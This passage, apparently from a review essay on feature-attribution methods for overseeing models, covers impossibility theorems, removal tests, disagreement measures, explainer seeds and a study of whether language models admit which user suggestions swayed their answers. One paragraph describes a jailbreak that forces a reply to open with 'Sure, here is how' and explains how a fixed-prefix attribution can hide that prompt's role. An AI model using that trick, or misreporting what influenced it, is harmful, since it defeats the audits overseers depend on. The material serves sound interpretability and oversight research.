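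A developer who confuses these questions may fix the wrong problem. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarising a document. The developer finds that most of the credit for the false word goes to the summary's earlier words and concludes that the document played no part. Nguyen calls this inference the self-attribution fallacy. The scores show what made the word likely at that point in the sentence, and may be a reason to change how the model generates text. To find out whether a passage in the document misled the model, the developer has to hold the earlier words fixed and divide the credit among the words of the document.

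Holding the earlier words fixed can also hide a prompt's influence. Suppose a prompt gets a model to begin its reply with "Sure, here is how", which makes the harmful words that follow likely. An overseer who explains only one of those later words, with the opening fixed, may attribute little to the prompt, even though it produced the opening. Nguyen also describes a contract for explaining the probability of the whole reply, which would include the prompt's effect on the opening. This is often the better question for a safety audit, but the answer won't show which part of the reply the prompt affected most.

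The model in these experiments also shows that a larger budget, the third step of the protocol, doesn't always make the scores converge. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks. As integrated gradients moves the input away from the baseline, the router switches between subnetworks and the output jumps, which the derivatives miss. Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output, which should be equal. On 60 questions, the median gap was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. With the routing frozen, it fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200, but the scores then leave out any effect the input has through the routing.

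### What a precise question leaves open

An overseer who has chosen a question still has to justify the choice. Nguyen leaves the choice of contract to the application, and Sarpong and Commey offer a checklist that discloses such choices but doesn't justify them. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) warns that a malicious developer can pick whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look reasonable. For example, if users complained that the filter blocks messages because of the word "kill", its vendor could truthfully publish an occlusion score of zero for that word. The best protection is to tie the question to a decision and settle it before anyone sees the scores.

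Some patterns in attributions also don't seem to answer any question an overseer would ask. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) created randomly labelled texts of 20 random tokens, such as full stops and commas. They trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on these texts ten times each and recorded which token each of six attribution methods scored highest. They reasoned that the top token should appear equally often in every position, since there was nothing to learn.

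On text made of full stops and commas, plain gradients had a position bias of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where 0 means an even spread over positions and 1 is the maximum bias. Integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16, but had a mild preference for full stops on ModernBERT. In all six combinations of two models and three kinds of random text, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others was also the most biased. For preferences between types of token, this held in four of the six.

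This gives the first view some support, since the outlier was usually the method to distrust. But the outlier changed with the task, so an overseer can't solve the problem by banning plain gradients. Kamp and colleagues also trained the models to recognise statements about causes, and arranged each set of three sentences in all six orders so that no position should matter more than another. On the texts that contained causal statements, integrated gradients was the most biased method for BERT, and a version of SHAP was the most biased for ModernBERT.

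Kamp and colleagues attribute these biases to the methods and not to the models, partly because the methods differ on the same model, but that doesn't quite follow. A network trained on random labels still computes some function, and it may be more sensitive to the first token than to the others. Plain gradients would then describe it correctly, and the other methods would differ because they measure something else. The data justify spreading importance evenly across positions, but the network may not depend on them evenly. Two common faithfulness measures, based on removing tokens, were close to zero for all six methods and could not detect the bias. To tell a biased method from a biased network, the researchers would have needed a network whose dependence on each position they knew in advance.

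## The view that only interventions can supply ground truth

Overseers rarely know in advance what a network's outputs depend on, but they can change its input and see how its output changes. On the third view, only such interventions can establish what an output depended on. Rerunning the safety filter without the word "kill" shows directly whether the false alarm depended on that word, while an attribution score only suggests what the rerun would show.

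People often act on that suggestion. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival result. The paper proves that, without further knowledge of the model, such inferences may be no better than guessing.

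### What the impossibility theorem proves

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP have both properties.

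The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously around its actual value and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. The class of possible models must also include functions that behave in the suspected way inside the neighbourhood and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly, and decides from the attribution alone. Then:

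chance of recognising a rising model + chance of recognising a falling model ≤ 1

Each probability is the worst case among models of its kind. A coin toss also reaches a total of 1, because it is right half the time in both cases. The same limit holds for any other pair of local behaviours, such as sensitivity and insensitivity to a feature.

For example, suppose a lender's model scores applicants by income alone, on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the applicant's income is 1. Completeness then requires income's attribution to equal the model's output at 1 minus its output at 0.

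| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Attribution | If income rises slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

Each model follows straight lines between these points and keeps its last slope beyond 1. A and B have the same attribution, but an applicant who earns a little more gains under A and loses under B. A and C are identical near the applicant but have different attributions. The proof generalises this construction. The model follows any chosen curve near the input and a straight line outside that neighbourhood, with the line tilted to give the feature any chosen score. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the constructed model is a sum of one-feature functions.

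A worst-case result may depend on models that nobody would train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random, they show that the sign of the score can be wrong at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test of predicting whether the output would rise or whether it was sensitive to the feature. On tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was near chance, but these tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they are weak evidence about whether an attribution finds the right region.

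### What the theorem leaves open

Of the five methods introduced at the start, this result covers only integrated gradients and Shapley values, because the other three are not complete. It therefore does not prove that attributions in general are no better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that plain gradients can always detect whether an output is sensitive to a feature, if the neighbourhood is small enough. They expect a similar impossibility result for the version of SHAP that uses conditional removal, but leave the proof to future work.

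The theorem also doesn't cover linear models, for which most methods recover the model's behaviour exactly. It assumes continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to discrete features with more than a few values. A word has only two values, present or absent, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to the safety filter. A Shapley value can still mislead there, but because of interactions between words.

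The theorem also doesn't show that the scores are wrong about what they are defined to measure. Models A and B both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant's income, and the score of 1 correctly measures that change. The mistake is to read it as a prediction about a small change in income. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result with a similar name, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. That result depends on there being equally good models that rank the features differently, while Bilodeau and colleagues ask what an attribution reveals about one fixed model.

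Their alternative is to query the model repeatedly. Suppose its output can change by at most one unit per unit of input, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials would detect this sensitivity 92% of the time. For ten features that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, detecting it over 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 trials. So interventions can succeed where scores fail, but the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together.

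### Testing what a language model relied on

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) limit the computation needed by removing one large unit, such as a user's suggested answer or a search result. They tell a language model to end its response by naming any information it relied on, then check this statement by asking the question again without that information.

Their definition of influence uses one answer with the information and four without it (N = 4):

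- The information is influential if the model gives the answer it points to and at most one of the other four answers matches (L = 1).
- It is non-influential if the model doesn't give that answer, or if at least three of the four match anyway (U = 3).
- They leave out the remaining cases, in which exactly two match.

In one of their examples, a user suggests that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in "Dallas", and the model agrees. It answers "Bobby Ewing" all four times it is asked without the suggestion, so the suggestion influenced its answer and the model should acknowledge that. In another, a user suggests that a Monopoly set has 32 houses. The model gives the same answer all four times without the suggestion, so it shouldn't credit the user.

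They measure performance by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential information that the model credits and the share of non-influential information that it doesn't credit. A model that always credits the information, never credits it or decides at random scores 0.50. In October 2026, they tested eleven frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 1,708 questions with user suggestions, and the scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. Nine of the models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of them, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 scored highest, crediting 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of those that had made no difference.

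Zhou and colleagues then used the removal results to train smaller models, a method they call CREDIT. They took each model's own responses, changed only the final statement to match the measured influence, and fine-tuned the model on the result. On user suggestions, the balanced accuracy of the final statements from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, rose from 0.49 to 0.86. As a control, they gave each training example the final statement from another example chosen at random. This taught the model the same format, but its accuracy was only 0.50, so the gain came from matching the statements to the measured influence. Accuracy was also 0.50 when they trained the model to acknowledge influence only in its reasoning.

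The 0.86 overstates how close the task is to being solved. A rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scores between 0.76 and 0.89 across the tested models and question sets, because models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. The rule is useless when the answer matches the suggestion and the user wants to know whether the model would have given it anyway. On those answers, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77, which is a better measure of what the model learned.

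Across user suggestions and five other types of information, the trained model still made 339 errors in 2,121 responses, or about one in six. In 197 of these errors, it failed to credit information that had influenced its answer, and in the other 142, it credited information that had made no difference. In 139 of those 142 cases, the answer agreed with the information, so the model was mostly mistaking agreement with the information for dependence on it.

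The labels appear sound. Annotators examined 100 of the errors and questioned the influence label in only eight. In one of these, the model had answered "rain" three times without the suggestion "raindrops", and the automatic judge did not count the two words as a match. Zhou and colleagues also estimate that drawing four new answers would leave 97% to 98% of the labels unchanged. But the labels describe what the model usually does, and a single response can differ. In one response, the model did not recognise a phrase and deferred to a search result. The removal test labelled that result non-influential because the model gave the same answer in three of four runs without it.

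### Agreement with valid interventions

In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turned the third view into a definition. They call an attribution faithful, for a given set of interventions and a tolerance ξ, if it meets two conditions:

1. Agreement: for every intervention in the set, |observed change − change predicted from the scores| ≤ ξ.
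2. Validity: the model's training included inputs altered in this way, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Under this definition, the overseer must name the interventions, and which ones they choose can determine which method is faithful. In the three-word filter, for example, "kill" and "murder" are substitutes. For a message that contains all three words, the table compares the actual effects of deleting words with the effects we would predict by adding up the scores.

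| Deleted words | Actual fall | Predicted by occlusion | Predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kill" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "tonight" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "kill" and "murder" | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| All three | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Occlusion gives the exact effect of deleting one word but is badly wrong for deleting both threatening words, so it would be the wrong choice for someone who plans to remove all the violent words at once. Shapley values are exact for deleting that pair but wrong for deleting "kill" alone.

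The validity condition addresses a different problem. If an overseer replaces a word with an input that never appeared in training, the output may reflect the unfamiliar input instead of the word's absence. Madsen and colleagues therefore built Steerling-8B, a model trained to restore randomly masked tokens. Because the mask appeared in training, an overseer can use it to represent a missing token. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so meeting the validity condition need not ruin a model's performance.

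However, masking a word does not necessarily remove its meaning, even when the model is familiar with masks. A model that has learned to restore hidden words may guess "kill" from the rest of "How do I … a Python process?" and treat the message much as before. Masking would then measure what the word adds to its context, which may be little even if the model relies on the idea of killing. A developer who wants to know how the model treats a message about something else would have to rewrite the sentence.

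Steerling-8B also shows that an attribution can be almost the same thing as an intervention. Madsen and colleagues define a token's score as the change in the output when the mask replaces it, which is occlusion with a trained baseline. For single tokens, the scores agree perfectly with the intervention because they are the same measurement. Only other interventions, such as masking two tokens at once, can test whether the scores predict anything new. Ranking attribution methods by the effect of deleting one word at a time likewise guarantees that occlusion will come first.

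### Redundant evidence

No list of scores can correctly predict the effect of every deletion in the three-word filter. "Kill" and "murder" would each need a score of 0 to match the effect of deleting either word alone, but their scores would need to add up to 1 to match the effect of deleting both. The best compromise scores each word at one third, which is still off by one third on all three deletions. The filter therefore has no faithful attribution with a tolerance below one third if the set of interventions includes all three.

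*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu et al., 2025) proves a general result of this kind for models that give every feature its own contribution. When features act jointly, such a model must make some error in predicting the effects of adding features. In the paper's calculations, the smallest possible total error grew exponentially with the number of features. Part of this growth occurs because the total includes the errors for all subsets of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature.

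They also prove that scores for groups of features can remove the error. In the filter, "kill" and "murder" would each get 1, the pair would get −1 whenever both are present, and "tonight" would get 0.3. These four numbers predict the effect of every deletion exactly. The method is less practical for a long text because a function of twenty words can have more than a million groups, so an overseer needs a reason to expect that only a few of them matter.

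Redundancy also limits the removal test that Zhou and colleagues use. Suppose a user and a search result give the same wrong answer, and the model repeats it. If either source is enough to produce that answer, removing only one leaves it unchanged, so the test labels each source non-influential. Removing both would show that the answer depended on them. Zhou and colleagues tested pairs of sources that gave conflicting answers, which avoids this case, but real documents often repeat each other.

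The same problem can arise with a single source. If the model already knows the answer, a search result may make it more confident without changing what it says. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that "non-influential" means only that they measured no change in the answer. An overseer could detect some of this support by measuring the answer's probability instead, but would then have to decide how large a change counts as influence. Researchers can avoid redundancy by planting the decisive fact in only one place, as needle-in-a-haystack tests do, but overseers of deployed models can't arrange the evidence this way.

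### Removal tests that contradict each other

Two tests of the same words can give different results depending on what replaces the words they remove. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and removed the rest, either by deleting them or by replacing them with text from other examples. It measured how much of the model's original prediction survived. To control for the damage that any removal causes, it did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. The win rate is the share of these random selections that the attribution beat, so a useless attribution should win about half the time.

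They tested seven language models with two kinds of attribution, gradients and attention weights (numbers inside the model that determine how much it draws on each token). The largest gap came from Llama 3.2 on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Attention won 86.4% of comparisons when they deleted the other tokens but only 42.6%, worse than chance, when they replaced them. Gradients for the same model won about 83% to 84% under both tests, so the two methods looked about equally good only under deletion.

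Most gaps were much smaller, with a median of 1.7 points across 21 combinations of models and short-text datasets, all using attention. Deletion usually gave the higher win rate on short texts, but replacement did for most models on long film reviews. On these reviews, Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. No fixed correction can therefore convert one test's result into the other's.

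Basu and Chakraborty also report that attributions lost to random selections more often than they won in 18 of the 56 English combinations tested with deletion. Only two of those 18 had win rates below 40%, so most were closer to uninformative than to systematically misleading. This is still a poor result for anyone hoping to use the scores, and a test without random selections would not have revealed it.

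The two tests disagree for much the same reason that attributions with different baselines do. Deletion tests whether the chosen words are enough on their own, while replacement tests whether they are enough when other text competes with them. In the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" may be enough alone but lose their effect beside "slow" and "familiar". Both tests correctly record what the model did, and their results conflict only when someone treats either one as the measure of the attribution's faithfulness.

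Basu and Chakraborty recommend running both tests and trusting an attribution more when the tests agree, as they did for the model Qwen on the sentence task (77.3% and 77.5%). This applies the first view to removal tests instead of attribution methods, and it has the same weakness. Both tests keep the same 20% of tokens, so they may share the errors caused by breaking up the text.

A method can also do well on a removal test because its scores are higher overall, not because they are more accurate. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, studied a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, then measures how close the output stays to the original. Higher scores keep more words, so the output changes less. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and beat six of the seven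 real methods. Those six kept only 8 to 21 words. Only Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62, did better than random.

They fix this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected number of words. For example, squaring scores of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.64 and 0.04, which lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.34 and preserves their order. After this correction, random scores came last on average for both language models they tested. On a companion test that removes high-scored words instead of keeping them, random scores still beat at least two of the eight real methods on each model. So the correction removes one unfair advantage, but how good a method looks can still depend on whether the test keeps or removes its top words.

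These failures are less serious when the altered input is one the model might ordinarily receive, such as a question without the user's suggestion, than when it is a string of fragments, such as a review without 80% of its tokens. The intervention should also match the decision that depends on it. A developer considering whether to hide users' suggestions from a model can run the model without them and observe the effect. The same experiment supplies only part of the evidence about why the model gave a particular answer, because it cannot distinguish a suggestion the model did not use from one that reinforced an answer the model would have given anyway.

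## How far methods disagree about one model

To measure disagreement between methods, researchers keep the model and the input fixed, change only the attribution method and compare the scores. They first have to decide what counts as a disagreement, and Krishna and colleagues asked 25 data scientists about this in interviews. Of them, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, but 24 thought the raw scores were not directly comparable. LIME's scores, for instance, are the coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP's add up to a predicted probability. The data scientists looked instead at which features ranked highest (usually the top 5 to 10), in what order and with which sign. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one attribution and against it in another.

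### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Two attributions of the message about the Python process show how the measures differ. Both attributions add up to the filter's score of 1.5.

| | "kill" | "process" | "Python" | "How" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attribution | +3.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Second attribution | +2.0 | +0.5 | −1.2 | +0.2 |

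Ranking the words by the size of their scores, regardless of sign, gives these results for the top three words and for all four:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement (top-k overlap) | Share of the top three words that both lists contain | 1.00 |
| Sign agreement | The same, if the word also has the same sign | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | The same, if the word also has the same position | 0.33 |
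| Signed rank agreement | The same, if both sign and position match | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the rankings of all four words | 0.80 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of word pairs that both lists put in the same order | 0.83 |

The same two attributions agree perfectly on one measure and only by a third on another. An auditor could use either to decide which words to read first, but they give opposite answers about whether "process" made the message look safer or more dangerous. A figure for how much methods disagree therefore means little without the name of the measure.

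### Results on tables, news and photographs

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradient times input, integrated gradients, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much, so the explainers' random seeds probably account for little of the disagreement.

Their first dataset came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. They trained a neural network to predict from seven features, such as age and number of prior crimes, whether the tool would rate a defendant as high or low risk. For 14 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated on multiple defendants, so features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. These are the worst cases, and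 with only seven features, a few swaps can make a correlation negative. Feature agreement was higher, but two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, so it cannot fall below 0.6 and needs a correction for chance.

Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The same pattern appeared in logistic regression, which is linear apart from the final conversion to a probability. Even in a linear model, plain gradients can rank features differently from gradient times input, because plain gradients leave out each feature's distance from the baseline, as in the example of the two investments. This part of the disagreement comes from the methods' definitions, so it would remain even if every method ran perfectly.

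The methods disagreed more on news text than on the tables. The model was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time, and it sorted news into four topics. Krishna and colleagues compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text, and rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Rank agreement is a strict measure, because a word that one method ranks fourth and another ranks fifth counts as a complete miss. Agreement rose on the COMPAS data when they gave partial credit for near misses. But on the news text, rank correlation was also low, even though it allows for near misses. LIME's average correlation with the other five methods was 0.273, and Kernel SHAP's was 0.113.

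The highest and lowest correlations both came from the photographs. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole regions that followed the outlines of objects, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, about what unrelated rankings would give.

### How practitioners choose

The user study in the journal version has 25 participants, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of attributions for COMPAS predictions, and 68% of responses said that the two mostly or completely disagreed. This figure depends on which examples the participants saw, so it doesn't estimate how often users would notice attributions conflicting in their own work. Krishna and colleagues write in the main text that they selected examples with high disagreement, but they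 write in an appendix that they selected those with the highest rank correlation.

When participants saw two methods disagree, they relied on Kernel SHAP 67% of the time if it was one of the two, and on gradient times input only 7% of the time. They based about a third of their reasons on a method's theory or publication date, another third on intuition about the features, and 23% on the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, none of which involves checking the attribution against the model.

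Relying on intuition to choose between explanations is especially risky for an auditor. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this could indicate biased data. An auditor who prefers a more sensible-looking list may discard the evidence of bias that the audit was meant to find.

The finding that 86% used an arbitrary rule or had no answer comes from a small sample. Of the 14 participants who said they had encountered disagreement in their own work, 12 were in this group, and the other two suggested measuring how faithful each attribution was.

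### Attention weights and text models

Many researchers have also treated a text model's attention weights as an attribution, since the model computes them anyway. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention is not explanation, because its rankings of words correlated weakly with those of gradient times input and occlusion. Others then cited higher correlations as evidence that they had made attention more faithful. This reasoning uses the established methods as a standard, so *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) tested whether those methods agree with one another.

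They used two datasets of film reviews and three of sentence pairs, where the model decides, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. On each, they trained an LSTM that reads in both directions and DistilBERT, a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models). They compared LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences between the network's activations on the input and on a baseline back to the features. They also included two approximations of Shapley values: Grad-SHAP, which builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT. Their measure was Kendall's τ:

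τ = (token pairs in the same order − token pairs in opposite order) / all token pairs

The average Kendall's τ between methods was 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, excluding pairs of methods that share most of their computation, such as integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP. If there are no ties, this means that two methods order 71% of token pairs the same way for the LSTM and 55% for DistilBERT, compared with 50% for random orderings.

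These are the averages for the shorter film reviews:

| Pair of methods | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are the most worrying pair, with a τ of 0.04 on DistilBERT. If both really approximate Shapley values against the same baseline, agreement this low means that at least one of them does it badly on that model. Neely and colleagues are too generous when they say that low agreement doesn't make either method wrong and only means that users cannot treat the two as interchangeable.

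Across all five datasets, attention's average τ with the other methods was 0.18 for the LSTM and 0.17 for DistilBERT. On DistilBERT, attention agreed with the established methods slightly more than those methods agreed with one another. The established methods would therefore also fail the standard that Jain and Wallace applied to attention.

The LSTM's low figure may also be due more to its attention than to the methods. When Neely and colleagues forced the LSTM to attend equally to every word, its accuracy on the shorter reviews was 82.3%, compared with 82.6% for learned attention. Because the learned weights improved accuracy so little, they may not identify the words that matter.

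### Why a low rank correlation doesn't prove a method wrong

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, a longer version of the study, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) gave three reasons why researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with other methods. They argue that no existing method can serve as the standard when the methods don't correlate with one another. They also show that similar attributions can have a low correlation. For one film review, almost every method highlighted "technically" and the heatmaps looked much alike, but the average τ was 0.01. Finally, they doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. If two words together make one sentence contradict another, there is no basis for ranking one word above the other.

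τ can be low even when two methods agree on the most important tokens. A text of 20 tokens has 190 token pairs. Suppose two methods agree on the top token and order the other 19 at random. The 19 pairs that include the top token are in the same order, and the rest cancel out on average, so τ averages 19/190, or 0.10. If the methods agreed on the top three tokens, in order, τ would still average only 0.28. DistilBERT's average of 0.11 could therefore come from methods that usually agree on the word an overseer would look at first, or equally from methods that agree weakly about everything.

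The argument from the lack of a standard is weaker, because the correlations would also all be low if most methods explained transformers badly. Neely and colleagues considered this explanation in 2021 and rejected it, concluding instead that agreement is a poor test. But their data don't rule it out, and it is harder to dismiss because attributions often failed to beat random selections in the removal tests.

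Their doubt about an ideal ranking is the most persuasive of the three, since the three-word filter has two opposite rankings that are both exact. But the doubt applies only when the question hasn't been specified. If an overseer asks what happens when a particular word is removed, there is a correct answer, and a method can get it wrong. Neely and colleagues accept that rank correlation is a fair test when the correct ranking is known, as it can be in artificial data.

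The 2021 paper instead recommended diagnostic tests of explanation quality. The 2022 paper suggested trying several methods and having people judge which explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly alongside such tests. The earlier advice is better for oversight, because human intuition is about which words a model should have used rather than which it did use.

### Measurements on newer language models

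Recent studies of language models tend to measure which attribution method is most faithful instead of how far the methods agree. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on six small models, using four measures of faithfulness and seven prompts. Their own method scores a token by how much less likely the response becomes when that token could have been any token that fits the context. It usually did better than the others or came close. But similar faithfulness scores don't show that two methods picked the same tokens. Shilpika and colleagues also note that the other five methods depend on settings the user chooses, so some of the disagreement in any such comparison may come from those settings.

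A test in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, by Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), comes closer to measuring disagreement. They built 2,000 texts, each joining part of a story to a science passage that contained the answer to a question. For the first token of the model's answer, they compared the credit each method gave to the relevant words in the science passage with the credit it gave to the story. Five methods, including integrated gradients and attention, gave more credit to the story on average in all four models tested (GPT-J, LLaMA, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5). The other five, including their own, gave more to the relevant words on average in all four.

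This may be a disagreement about which passage the answer came from, which would be much more serious than one about word order. However, a method that spread its credit evenly over the whole text would also score below zero, because the story contains far more words than the relevant part of the science passage. Credit adds up to one for each text, so no score should exceed 1, yet the five positive scores range from 2.05 to 5.10. The sizes of the scores are therefore best ignored, though their signs suggest that the methods fall into two groups.

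*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines the explanations that models write for their own decisions about whether two records describe the same thing. Each model scores the features that mattered and proposes changes to the records that would reverse its decision. The share of changed features that were also among the top-scored ones was low for ChatGPT-5 and especially for Llama-3.1, and higher for Claude-4.6, whichever prompt the researchers used. Unlike computed attributions, these explanations can conflict because a model may be unable to identify what its own decision depended on.

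None of these experiments repeats the older measurements on a current model, so they don't show whether disagreement has shrunk since 2022. The older figures may not apply to current models, because DistilBERT classifies a text once, while current models write long answers. Nguyen's experiments showed that, for long answers, even a single method gives different rankings depending on which earlier tokens may receive credit.

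### What makes disagreement worse

Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement grows with the number of features. Methods agreed less on a dataset of loan applicants with 20 features than on COMPAS with seven, at least on the measures that require matching positions. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a longer list has more positions where methods can differ. When the researchers added two more tabular datasets and compared neural networks on data with 7 to 128 features, they saw no drastic change, except that LIME and Kernel SHAP correlated much less with the other methods at 128 features. One possible cause is estimation error, because both methods estimate their scores from samples, and those samples have more combinations to cover as the number of features grows.

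Finer units have a clearer effect, though the contrast between 0.90 for regions and 0.001 for pixels exaggerates it because the two figures come from different pairs of methods, and integrated gradients and SmoothGrad already disagreed on tables. A fair test would add up each gradient method's pixel scores within each region and compare the totals. Still, Krishna and colleagues report similarly strong disagreement at the pixel level for other pairs of gradient methods, which is hard to explain by the choice of pair. When Kamp and colleagues compared the same methods on phrases instead of tokens, agreement rose by more than chance would explain. How a model splits words can matter too. Shilpika and colleagues found that "Question", a single token, received a higher score than "Passage", which the models split in two.

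The fall from 0.43 to 0.11 between the LSTM and DistilBERT suggests that methods disagree more about more complex models, but the two models also differ in training and in how they split words into tokens. Comparing the LSTM's results on two tasks avoids this problem. Its average τ across all methods, including attention, was 0.42 on film reviews and 0.23 on sentence pairs. In a film review, a word such as "witty" can indicate a positive review almost on its own, whereas in a sentence pair a word matters mainly through its relation to the other sentence.

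Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods disagree more about complex models because these models are harder to approximate, so the methods are more likely to be wrong in different ways. A less pessimistic explanation, based on the second view, is that complex models contain more interactions, which correct attributions divide differently. The agreement figures fit both explanations.

Methods usually agree more when they are built on similar principles. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) finds this pattern in a neighbouring field, where methods score training examples instead of parts of the input. It compares 12 methods from four families. Methods in the same family gave similar rankings, but those in different families were not reliable substitutes for each other.

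For input attributions, though, a method's family does not reliably predict which other methods it will agree with. On DistilBERT, integrated gradients agreed more with LIME than with DeepLIFT on three of the five datasets, although LIME works by deleting words and the other two work from inside the network. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs but must have been further apart on news. Kernel SHAP's average correlation there was 0.113, so a correlation of 0.90 with LIME would require its correlations with the other four methods to be negative on average.

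An auditor therefore needs to know how closely two methods usually agree on a model before drawing conclusions from a single case. On the shorter film reviews, integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP had an average τ of 0.97 for the LSTM, so one more match adds almost no information, but a clear mismatch deserves investigation. For DistilBERT on the same reviews, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT averaged 0.05, so a mismatch is normal and no reason to suspect that particular prediction.

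## Whether seeds and reference models reveal error or real difference

Scores can also change when the attribution method stays the same. An overseer can rerun the method on the same model with a new explainer seed, retrain the model with a new training seed, or compare the model with a reference model of another kind, such as a logistic regression instead of a neural network. Only a new explainer seed leaves the model, and therefore the correct answer, unchanged, but researchers often describe the changes in all three cases as unstable explanations.

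### A new explainer seed

SHAP fills in an absent feature with values from other cases in the data, called background rows. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much the choice of rows affects the scores. They drew 100 rows at random, as many SHAP tutorials do, and repeated the calculation with five seeds for the same model and inputs. They trained one transformer on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, some of whom fell seriously behind on their payments. For this model, two runs gave different features the highest score in 42.9% of comparisons, and the set of top three features differed in 49%.

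This is sampling error from the choice of rows alone, because the calculation covered all 1,024 subsets of the ten features. Increasing the number of rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of changed top-three sets from 49% to 19%. The typical error in a score should fall further, to about a quarter of its size, but even a small error can swap two features with nearly equal scores. More rows also take more computation, and even with 100, one run over the 9,000 test cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

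Each set of 100 rows stands in for the whole training set here, so the differences in scores between draws are errors in estimating the scores for that larger baseline. If the user had chosen the rows for a reason, each set could be treated as its own baseline, and the differences would not be errors because each list of scores would be exact for its own set.

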